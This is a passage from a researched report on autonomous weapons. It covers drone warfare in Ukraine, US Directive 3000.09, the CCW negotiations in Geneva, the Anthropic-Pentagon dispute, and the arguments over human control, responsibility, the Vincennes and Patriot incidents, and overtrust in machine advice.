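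Claims about Russian weapons go further. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russian forces struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that had an autonomous guidance system, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. The Kyiv strike does not show that a machine selected its target, because autonomous guidance may mean only that the drone navigated on its own to a building someone had chosen. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Is Reshaping Air Warfare With AI Drones That Hunt Without GPS* (2026) also relies on Ukrainian experts. These experts are best placed to examine wreckage, but they also have a strong interest in warning other countries about the threat.

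Wreckage is limited evidence too. It may show that a drone carried a camera and a powerful processor, but the same parts could be used to navigate, to follow a target that an operator had marked, or to search for a target. Similarly, a United Nations panel on Libya in 2021 listed the Turkish Kargu-2 among autonomous weapons that had hunted retreating forces the year before, but it did not establish that any particular attack had taken place without an operator's decision.

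Kryzhanivska adds that Russia has been sending dozens of jet-powered drones by day, although they are more effective at night, and that analysts think it is doing so to train and calibrate autonomous systems. If they are right, Russia is accepting heavier losses now to collect examples for training vision systems and make later attacks more accurate. Ukraine is adapting too. "Any advantage you get is temporary," the electronic warfare analyst Thomas Withington told Laichter and Moroziuk.

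### What armed ground robots do

Ground robots still rely more on human operators than aircraft do. In 2007 the US Army sent three small robots with machine guns, called SWORDS, to Iraq. Operators controlled the guns, and there are no confirmed reports that the robots fired at an enemy. Ukraine has since used ground robots on a far larger scale, mostly to carry supplies, bring back the wounded and lay mines. These jobs were on SRI's 1982 list, which included a robot porter and a mine-laying machine. A person usually steers the robots because mud, craters and rubble are still harder for a computer to navigate than open sky.

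Some of Ukraine's robots are armed. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade said that it had attacked Russian positions north of Kharkiv with only ground robots and drones, some of them carrying machine guns. Soldiers took part from a distance. Another unit has claimed that a robot with a heavy machine gun held a position for 45 days, with soldiers servicing it about every two days. This robot exceeded SRI's forecast for endurance, which was that a sentry would last 24 hours on its own power, but it was less autonomous than forecast because an operator watched through its camera and fired the gun.

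In July 2025 Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade reported that it had captured Russian soldiers without sending any infantry. A robot carrying explosives hit the soldiers' shelter. As a second robot approached, they wrote on a piece of cardboard that they wanted to surrender and held it up. The operators read the message on video, held back the second robot and used a drone to lead the men to Ukrainian lines.

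## What do governments now require of the people who operate weapons?

The law of war forbids attacks on soldiers who have clearly surrendered, so the Ukrainian operators had to hold back their second robot once they read the message on the cardboard. But no treaty requires a person to be watching when an armed robot arrives. Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and in November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years drafting them, without deciding whether the result would be binding. For now, the main written rules are national, and the best known is a US Department of Defense directive.

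### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" demands

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air, whereas Congress's 1987 restriction had held back one group of armed robots. Its central rule requires designers to make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (Department of Defense, *DoDD 3000.09*, 2012). The Pentagon rewrote much of the directive in January 2023 but kept this phrase. CNAS (2023), a Washington research institute, pointed out that the phrase had become central to the American position at the United Nations.

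The Pentagon's directive does not require a person to approve each attack. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ..." (quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, 2012), and it sets out how officials can approve such a weapon. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

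Neither version explains which level of judgement is appropriate, as the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that follows weapons policy, noted in 2023. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right amount of human judgement differs between weapons, kinds of fighting and even functions of the same weapon. A person can exercise that judgement when deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand.

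An officer might send a weapon like the Harpy drone to search a valley for half an hour and attack one type of radar. Before the launch, the officer judges that only the enemy uses that radar and that no civilians live near the likely sites. On the American reading, this can be enough human judgement, even though the weapon will choose the individual radar. Nobody has to check the area again, even if the enemy parks the radar beside a school ten minutes after the launch.

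The directive requires a weapon, once launched, to finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request further instructions from an operator. Engineers have to test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to defeat it. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, show them the weapon's status and give them a clear way to switch its functions on and off.

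The Department of Defense directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to do so "with appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, treaties, weapon safety rules and the rules of engagement. Most of these duties would also apply to a soldier with a rifle. The directive's requirements for designers, testers and senior officials are more specific.

### Which weapons need senior approval

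If the US Army wanted to build SRI's Light Fighting Sentry today, and the sentry could fire without waiting for an order, the project would have to pass two senior reviews:

1. Designers show that the sentry will leave commanders enough judgement over its use and will stay within the time and area they set. Lawyers make a preliminary review.
2. Three senior officials decide whether formal development can begin. They are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
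3. Engineers build and test the sentry, and the Army prepares training and operating procedures.
4. Lawyers review the finished weapon.
5. Three senior officials decide whether troops can have it. The under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the one for research.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews, but not the legal review. A robotic sentry that passed review could shoot people without anyone approving each shot, as long as commanders used it within the limits the reviewers had accepted.

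Many weapons do not need these reviews, and some fall outside the directive. The table shows how the 2023 rules would apply to several older designs if the United States proposed those designs now.

| Weapon | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Light Fighting Sentry, firing unless someone stops it | Senior review | It selects people as targets |
| Light Fighting Sentry, waiting for an order to fire | No senior review | An operator selects each target |
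| Harpy | Senior review | It selects individual radars by itself |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | No senior review | Its crew supervises it while it defends their ship against missiles |
| Drone that follows a vehicle its operator has marked | No senior review | An operator selected the vehicle |
| Captor | Outside the directive | It is a mine |
| Unarmed robot scout | Outside the directive | It carries no weapon |

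Phalanx falls under an exemption for weapons that protect crewed ships, vehicles and bases against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. An operator must supervise the weapon, and the exemption applies only when the targets are objects. The 2012 version explicitly excluded people as targets. The 2023 version extended the exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. It also exempts non-lethal attacks on equipment, such as jamming.

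Captor, a mine, is one of the most autonomous weapons in the table, but the directive does not cover it. The Department of Defense excludes mines, cyber weapons, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator guides by hand. Separate rules cover mines, but their exclusion makes the directive a poor guide to everything the United States might allow a machine to attack.

The 2012 directive also covered the loss of a radio link, which SRI's plan had left unresolved. A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must not start choosing new targets when it loses contact, but it may still attack a target that an authorised operator has already selected. The Ukrainian drones that continue towards a marked vehicle after jamming would meet this requirement.

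The 2023 revision mostly clarified the procedure. Breaking Defense reported that the revision lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24, included a flowchart of the decisions officials must make, and set up a working group to help projects through those decisions, but added no major new limits on autonomous weapons.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, known as NSPM-11. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, required a review every year to keep pace with AI. It is unclear from the public record whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the American rules.

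The memorandum's purpose suggests the direction of any change. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* quotes the memorandum's instruction to "responsibly accelerate the use of AI" in intelligence and warfare. A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) worried that a quick rewrite might shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement, and asked what the Pentagon would do about the risks to American and allied troops.

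Analysts at CSIS, a Washington research institute, argued instead that the Pentagon should treat sensors, analysis and weapons as one weapon system because software now links them so closely. A review of the missile battery's launcher alone, for instance, would not cover the program that labels an aircraft "hostile".

### What the UN negotiators agreed to regulate

The UN talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. In 2023 the members asked the group to write the elements of an "instrument", which can mean either a treaty or a voluntary document.

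The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drafted a text and revised it during 30 days of formal meetings spread over three years. The group adopted it on 4 September 2026. The text describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and technical components that, working together, can identify, select and attack a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

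Before the group adopted the text, In den Bosch explained how to read this. According to the United Nations transcript, the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers built it to do. Phalanx would probably count on that reading, because it could shoot down a piloted aircraft, although the Navy bought it to stop missiles.

The chair also distinguished between a specific group of targets and a category of targets. If soldiers send a weapon against a particular column of tanks, they have chosen the targets themselves, and the weapon can fall outside the description. A weapon sent to attack any tank in a valley falls within the description because it selects which objects to attack. The American directive makes a similar distinction with the term "specific target groups".

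EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, finds a weakness in the part about components. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", so a weather station that sent useful data to a missile battery would not count as a component if the battery could fire without it. The final text requires only that they operate together. Sari argues that in a network where any of several sensors might supply the target, nobody can say in advance which combination is the weapon. Governments might then have to legally review equipment that is not a weapon. This would partly meet CSIS's demand to look at the whole chain, but it would be much less certain where the chain ends.

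### How the words about human control changed

The December 2025 draft of the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It also repeated the existing ban on attacking civilians and would bar governments from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. Governments could keep a few such weapons, but only for training and developing countermeasures.

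The United States objected to the wording on control. According to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a record of the talks published by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, American diplomats argued that existing law does not require "human control", that governments understand the term in different ways, and that combining it with "judgment" would add still more interpretations. They wanted the text to spell out existing legal duties and practical steps for meeting them.

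The September text requires "control and human judgment" instead, so the word "human" no longer describes "control". The United States did not want to describe control as human, but its own directive already requires human judgment. The new wording looks like a compromise with the American objection, though the wording alone does not prove it. According to the United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier version but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans would exercise the control.

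Turkey accepted the same wording but interpreted it differently. Its delegate stated for the record that the wording sets no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct control during every phase of a weapon's use. The delegate also read the text as allowing autonomous functions within limits that a person had already authorised, and said the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

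Austria's delegate made the opposite complaint at a preparatory meeting a week later, saying that a few delegations had forced through deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegate still thought the text was a solid basis for negotiating a treaty. Governments had therefore agreed on a sentence about control but disagreed about whether it added anything to the law.

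### What would make human control "meaningful"?

Campaigners and many governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which no treaty defines. The British group Article 36 introduced it in 2013 and later explained it as four requirements. The weapon must be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user must have accurate information about the intended result, how the weapon works and where it will operate. A person must make a timely judgement and be able to intervene in time. Someone must be accountable for the result.

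This standard is different from keeping a human in the loop. An officer might have ten minutes to approve 60 targets, or ten seconds for each, with a screen that shows only a label and a percentage. The officer would be in the loop for every attack but lack the information and time to judge any of them.

A Phalanx crew might switch the gun to automatic for five minutes after checking that no friendly aircraft are nearby. They don't approve each shot, but they know what the gun will attack and can turn it off. Some supporters of meaningful human control would accept this arrangement, at least against missiles. The phrase "meaningful human control" therefore leaves open whether a person must approve each attack, which helps explain why so many governments can support it.

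The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has made more specific proposals since 2021. It wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict or explain. For all others, it wants limits on the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use, and it wants people to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. Under these rules, crews could keep using Phalanx if they used it only against missiles, but SRI's sentry could not fire at people on its own, however accurate it became.

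### The votes in New York and the conference in Geneva

The Geneva group worked by consensus, but governments could vote at the UN General Assembly in New York. The table shows the votes in its First Committee, where all UN members consider disarmament resolutions before the full Assembly adopts them.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | The UN Secretary-General should collect governments' views |
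| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Governments should hold informal talks in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Governments should finish the Geneva text with a view to negotiations |

Russia voted against all three resolutions. The United States voted for the one in 2023 and against the one in 2025, so its opposition to a treaty had become firmer. These votes show wide support for continuing the talks but are weaker evidence of support for any particular rule. None of the resolutions created a legal duty or asked governments to ban a weapon.

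Support for starting negotiations grew before the CCW's review conference in November 2026. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed the draft elements as a record of much of what governments agreed on.

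The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over the rights of observers. Russia used the dispute to hold up the proceedings, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort to start treaty negotiations. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

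That was not enough under the consensus rule. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented the 128 parties from agreeing to negotiate a treaty. On 21 November, the parties instead gave the expert group until the end of 2028 to write an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it would be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", and the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules.

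The main governments had given different reasons for their positions:

- **The United States** favoured voluntary standards. It accepts that people must exercise judgement over the use of force, but rejects "human control" as a legal requirement.
- **Russia** argued that existing law already covers these weapons and that nobody had made a convincing case for new restrictions. It agreed that human control is important for obeying the law, but wanted each government to choose the form of that control.
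- **China** welcomed the September text and supported developing rules within the CCW by consensus. In earlier papers it had proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, without human control throughout, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to learn in ways people did not expect.

China's definition would cover very few weapons if all five conditions had to apply. A robot that chose and killed people by itself would not be banned if its operator could switch it off. Russia's position would allow even more variation in practice, because one government could require approval for each shot while another treated the decision to switch on a weapon as sufficient control.

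The treaty's supporters could still negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did for the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. A majority could then adopt a stronger text, but the United States, Russia and China never joined either of those treaties. Russia has called discussion in other forums counterproductive.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, also disputed whether a company could set stricter limits on the military use of its AI than the government did. In January the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic sought assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons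 Rules*, Anthropic rejected contract changes that removed its safeguards against these uses, and the Pentagon took coercive action against it in February and March.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems. It used two different laws, which led to separate court cases. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one.

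The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

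The courts considered how far the government could go in acting against a supplier, and neither ruling settled how much human judgement a weapon needs. But "any lawful use" could include autonomous weapons, because Directive 3000.09 allows those that pass its reviews. A contract with Anthropic's safeguards would have kept Claude out of at least some of these weapons.

The directive has no "fully autonomous" category, and it treats a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can override it. The parties to such a contract would therefore have had to decide whether the restriction covered a gun that fires by itself while a soldier watches.

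### What Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen

After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, November 2026).

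The two governments' other accounts were less specific. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*, China said the countries should keep AI "always under human control". That statement concerns AI in general and does not mention who must approve an attack, although it sounds stronger than Bessent's version.

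Even if both leaders meant what Bessent described, "involved" could cover most of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, from an officer who approves every shot to one who turns on an automatic defence and leaves it unattended. Without a written text, neither government can easily show that the other has broken the agreement.

An earlier understanding was narrower and clearer because it specified the weapon and the decision it covered. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. It was still a political statement without inspections.

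The Shenzhen talks did have a channel for officials to work out details. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the United States had announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a line of communication for AI incidents after a summit that month.

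## How do the early reasons for human control compare with today's arguments?

In both Bessent's and China's accounts of the Shenzhen talks, people were always to keep a role, however good the machines became. American engineers of the 1980s rarely argued for a permanent human role. Most of them kept a person at the controls because computer vision was poor, computers could not tell friend from foe, or soldiers did not yet trust them. The engineers wrote little about who would be responsible for a wrongful death, which is now one of the main objections to autonomous weapons.

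### The reasons on record

| Reason for keeping a person | Evidence from the period | How well documented |
|---|---|---|
| Technical limits | Sheridan and Verplank wrote that nobody could yet build an intelligent, fully autonomous robot | Very well |
| Target identification | An operator would fire the simpler version of SRI's sentry until it could tell friend from foe | Well |
| Soldiers' trust | Navy engineers and an Air Force committee warned against fielding robots too early | Well |
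| Responsibility | Senators asked whether the president could decide in time, and CPSR's members asked whether machines should kill at all | Mostly by critics and politicians |
| Law | DARPA mentioned commanders' concern about changing rules of engagement | Barely |

Harmon and Gage (1984), two engineers at the Naval Ocean Systems Center, gave the fullest discussion of trust. In *Current Technical Research Issues of Autonomous Robots Employed in Combat*, they argued that robots would change war only if commanders had well-founded confidence in them. Confidence would bring money for development, which would bring experience and more confidence. A robot that failed in battle could reverse the process, so they warned developers not to oversell their machines.

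Harmon and Gage also worried that an enemy might get into an armed robot's software and turn its weapons on the soldiers beside it. They wanted proof that robots could resist such attacks before the services used them widely, and they admitted that existing computer security methods did not provide it.

In their best-known example, they asked how to program an infantry robot to distinguish a deaf nun from a Soviet soldier pretending to be one. A spoken challenge would not help, because neither would answer. If the robot spared everyone dressed as a nun, the enemy might discover this and send 10,000 soldiers in habits.

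The law of war protects the nun, and it forbids soldiers to attack while posing as civilians. But Harmon and Gage discussed the case under the heading of reliability, as a situation the designers had not planned for, and their paper does not mention the law. SRI's account of how its sentry would operate and the Defense Science Board's appendix on attack vehicles do not mention it either.

This is weak evidence that the engineers thought the law was unimportant. Since 1974 the Pentagon had required its lawyers to review new weapons, so the engineers could reasonably have left legal questions to them. Still, these documents are not evidence that early planners kept people in control for legal reasons.

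### Was the operator a stopgap?

Several Army projects treated remote control as a step toward autonomy. Zimmerman's *Robotic Reconnaissance Vehicle with Terrain Analysis* describes a scout that soldiers would first drive by radio from a van. Later, a more advanced navigation system would let the scout drive itself. The National Academies approved of the Army's plan to give its small anti-tank robot much more autonomy.

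SRI's definition of its weapons category also left little for an operator to do. Brown and colleagues wrote that these machines would find and destroy targets "consistent with broad guidance from their users". A soldier could give such guidance by telling a robot sentry to shoot "moving troops", without choosing the individual targets.

Herzfeld's attack vehicles are the best test of whether human control was only a stopgap. If planners had kept people in control on principle, a person would presumably have approved the attacks even after computers could recognise targets. Herzfeld's group expected computers to recognise targets and described no one approving the attacks. The group did want a land scout before a land attack vehicle, but only because a machine has to be able to cross the ground before it can do anything more complicated there.

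Poor machine vision does not fully explain the early support for human control. SRI kept an override even in the full version of its sentry, which was supposed to be able to tell friend from foe, and Everett wanted people on hand to deal with surprises.

*Robots on the Battlefield* (Fulsang, 1985) takes a third position. It proposed an anti-tank robot whose sensor would detect, classify and engage targets without help. Fulsang, who managed combat and security projects at Odetics, a maker of walking robots, was confident about the technology and wrote that experimental radars could already distinguish an American M60 tank from a Soviet T-64. Yet he expected it to be "many years before a robot will be permitted" to hunt and destroy an enemy with complete autonomy, especially near friendly troops.

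Fulsang's word "permitted" suggests that someone would withhold permission even from a machine that worked, but he did not say who or why. The most likely reason is fear of hitting friendly troops, since he thought the restriction would be strictest near them. That would again be a doubt about whether the machine could tell friendly troops from the enemy.

He also wanted one person to handle at least a squad or platoon of robots, in addition to commanding soldiers. That operator could give general orders but would have little time to examine each target, so the plan would keep a human in the system without providing much of a check on individual shots.

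The operator was therefore a stopgap until machines could steer and, in most of the designs, until they could identify targets. The override on SRI's sentry and Everett's argument for people who can improvise remained relevant for longer.

### Who is responsible when a machine commits a war crime?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow started much of the modern debate about responsibility with *Killer Robots* (2007). He asked whom a court should blame if an autonomous weapon did something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The US Army was then planning a largely robotic force for 2012 under its Future Combat Systems programme.

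Suppose that an autonomous sentry shoots soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Sparrow considered three candidates:

1. **The designers.** They built the sentry to make its own choices and may have warned the army that some would be unexpected.
2. **The commanding officer.** The officer sent the sentry to its post but did not choose these targets and could not have predicted the choice.
3. **The sentry.** Nobody can punish a machine in any meaningful sense.

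Sparrow objected to always blaming the officer for what an autonomous weapon does, because officers would then sometimes be "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). He thought that fighting a just war requires somebody to be justly responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that armies should not use these weapons.

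The best reply is that armies already divide responsibility for things that no single person controls. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the chain of command can do the same for autonomous weapons. In the example, a general may have approved the sentry for a place where surrenders were likely, a tester may have ignored a failed trial, and the officer may have left it switched on for too long. Each would be responsible only for their own decision.

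The philosopher Michael Robillard goes further in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017). He denies that these weapons are wrong in principle and thinks it is a mistake to talk of a machine making its own decisions. In a post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre that year, *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong*, he concluded that there are "no killer robots, just us". If he is right, the sentry's shot results from earlier human choices, and investigators should look for those.

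Schulzke's reply works well when somebody was careless, but less well when everyone took reasonable care and the weapon failed in a way nobody could have expected. Pomerleau did not know that his driving program was relying on roadside grass until it swerved at a bridge. If a targeting program had learned to rely on a similar cue, an investigation might find a cause but no one who deserved punishment.

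Whether that would be a moral problem depends on what responsibility is for. Fatal accidents without a culprit already happen in war, as when a well-maintained missile goes astray. Oimann and Tollon (2024) argue that writers on responsibility gaps often talk past one another because they do not state their assumptions about responsibility. Someone who thinks blame must be deserved will see a gap here, while someone who sees responsibility mainly as a way for people to hold one another to account may think an army can close the gap by deciding in advance who must answer.

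The sensor networks that concerned Aurel Sari make the practical problem harder because, as more people contribute to an attack, each can more easily believe that somebody else was checking it.

### Could a robot obey the law better than a soldier?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the strongest moral case for autonomous weapons in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) and related papers. He argued that soldiers commit crimes out of fear, anger or a desire for revenge. In a 2006 survey by the US Army's medical service, about 10 per cent of soldiers and marines in Iraq said they had unnecessarily hit civilians or damaged their property. Arkin argued that a robot has no such emotions and, because it does not need to protect its own life, can hold its fire until the target is confirmed.

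Arkin proposed a final program to check each planned attack against written rules drawn from the law of war and the soldiers' orders. It would release the weapon only if no rule forbade the attack and an order called for it. The robot would also keep a record, which might discourage soldiers nearby from committing crimes. Arkin argued that even an imperfect robot would save lives if it broke the law less often than soldiers did, and he supported a moratorium until robots could meet that standard.

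His argument reverses the usual burden of proof. If robots did kill fewer civilians, anyone who insisted on human control would have to justify the additional deaths.

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, answered that the rules are useless without the facts they depend on. In *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012), he argued that robots lacked three things needed to distinguish civilians from fighters. Their sensors and vision programs were not good enough. They had no definition of a civilian that a programmer could put into code, since the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions defines civilians only as people who are not combatants. They also lacked the common sense to understand what people were doing and why.

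A man digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or clearing a drain, and even an excellent camera may not show which. Arkin's final program would apply its rules correctly to whatever label it received, but a wrong label could still lead to an unlawful attack.

Computer vision has improved enormously since 2012, so Sharkey's point about sensors is weaker than it was. His point about understanding people has lasted better. The best reply to it is to keep autonomous weapons out of situations that require such understanding. A weapon that attacks only missiles over open sea does not have to judge what a man with a spade is doing. Sharkey's argument is therefore strong against machines that would hunt people in a town, but weak against Phalanx.

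Arkin's comparison of robots with soldiers also remains largely untested. There is plenty of evidence that soldiers break the law, but no comparable evidence about how robots would behave doing the same work.

### The argument from dignity

Some critics would object to Arkin's robot even if it never made a mistake. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, argued in a 2013 report that a person should not die by the decision of a machine that cannot grasp what a death means. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic similarly objected in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) that autonomous weapons would reduce the people they target to data points.

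CPSR's members had asked a related question in 1984, but the objection played no visible part in the engineering studies. Technical progress affects this argument less than the others because it does not depend on an error rate.

The dignity argument has a serious weakness. Artillery shells and mines kill people every day without anyone considering the individual victim, and it is hard to see how death from a shell fired at a map reference is more dignified than death from an autonomous weapon. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser offer a more precise version of the argument, which Robillard's article disputes. They hold that nobody can write moral judgement as a set of rules, and that a machine cannot act for the right reasons even when it does the right thing.

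A defender of the dignity argument can answer that artillery is also morally troubling, or that a gunner at least decides to attack a particular place at a particular time. The second answer helps only if autonomous weapons remove this decision. The difference from artillery is small if an officer sends a machine to a valley for half an hour because an enemy unit is there, but large if the machine searches for several weeks and chooses among all the people it detects.

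### Do speed and jamming force autonomy?

The military case for autonomy has changed less than the moral debate. In 1984, Harmon and Gage already thought cooperating robots might respond quickly enough to give an army an advantage over a larger enemy. Phalanx showed that some attacks leave no time for a person to approve each shot. Jamming in Ukraine has since given both sides a strong reason to move more of the control on board their drones.

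Speed is a convincing reason to automate defence against missiles when the target is an object and the crew can watch. It is much less convincing for attacks that an army starts itself. A commander who wants to strike a parked vehicle can usually wait a minute for somebody to look at the picture. Waiting might lose the military an opportunity, which is less serious than losing a ship to a missile.

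Supporters of autonomy can reply that a minute may be too long to wait for a human decision if the enemy's machines act without one. This is a real problem when two drone swarms fight. It is also a reason for governments to agree on limits, since otherwise both sides could end up with faster weapons, less control and no lasting advantage.

People can still choose targets despite jamming. Ukraine uses some drones that operators control through a fibre-optic cable and others that follow a vehicle a person has marked. Jamming creates the most pressure to let machines choose targets when the targets are moving, are too far away for a cable and can't be marked in advance.

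### The Vincennes: good data and a wrong decision

All of these arguments assume that human involvement is useful. Having a human in the loop did not stop the American cruiser USS Vincennes from shooting down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988. The ship's captain approved the attack, which killed all 290 people on board.

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and controls the ship's missiles. The Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the system's recordings with what the crew had reported:

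| | Recorded data | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Type of aircraft | Airbus on a scheduled flight | Iranian F-14 fighter |
| Height | Climbing steadily | Descending towards the ship |
| Radio identification | Civilian code | Military code |

The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner had taken off from an airport that Iran's air force also used, and a sailor probably picked up a military signal from another aircraft on the ground there. After somebody called the airliner an F-14, several crew members interpreted new information as consistent with that. The investigators thought that stress and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major role.

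Having time to decide helps only if people can use it to find out that they are wrong. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The officers who cancelled the false nuclear alert of June 1980 took about as long, but they could compare evidence with other command posts and were not already in a battle.

Arkin cited the Vincennes as a kind of human failure that robots could avoid. A program that compared successive altitude readings would have detected that the airliner was climbing, which supports his point, but it might also have accepted the false military signal. The inquiry judged that Aegis had worked as designed and recommended clearer displays, because the ship's large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

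The Navy was investigating itself, and its public report did not mention that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian waters. That omission matters for judging the ship's overall conduct, but it does not change the evidence that the crew misread correct data.

### Patriot: a wrong label and a trusting crew

The Patriot air-defence system failed in nearly the opposite way. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries killed three allied airmen: the two-man crew of a British Tornado on 23 March and the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April.

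The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss reconstructed the events:

1. Patriot's computer classified the returning aircraft as a missile of the type that homes in on radars.
2. The screen showed this missile heading straight for the battery.
3. The system sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed.
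4. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

The computer's criteria for such a missile were very broad because they covered many models from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have. The battery's main communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could not easily check with anyone else. They had trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

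Much like the officer at the invented missile battery, the crew could make the final decision but had little except a label to base it on.

*Patriot System Performance* (2005), a review by the Pentagon's science advisers, found that the system's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, which it did not face. Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The advisers wanted operators to have more involvement and control.

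Given these figures, even a very accurate computer can be dangerous. Suppose that it recognises all nine missiles and mistakes only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It will then label about four friendly aircraft as missiles, so nearly a third of its missile reports will be wrong. An operator who knows that the computer is right about aircraft 99.99 per cent of the time may still be wrong to trust it when it reports a missile.

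### How readily people follow a machine's advice

The Patriot crews had little time and military training, so it might seem that other people would be more sceptical. Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested this in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), with more than 500 participants in two experiments. A simulated drone mission went like this:

1. Eight pictures flashed by, each for less than a second, with a symbol marking it as friend or enemy.
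2. One of the pictures returned without its symbol, and the participant had to identify it and choose whether to fire.
3. A robot gave its own opinion, which was in fact random.
4. The participant could keep or change the decision.

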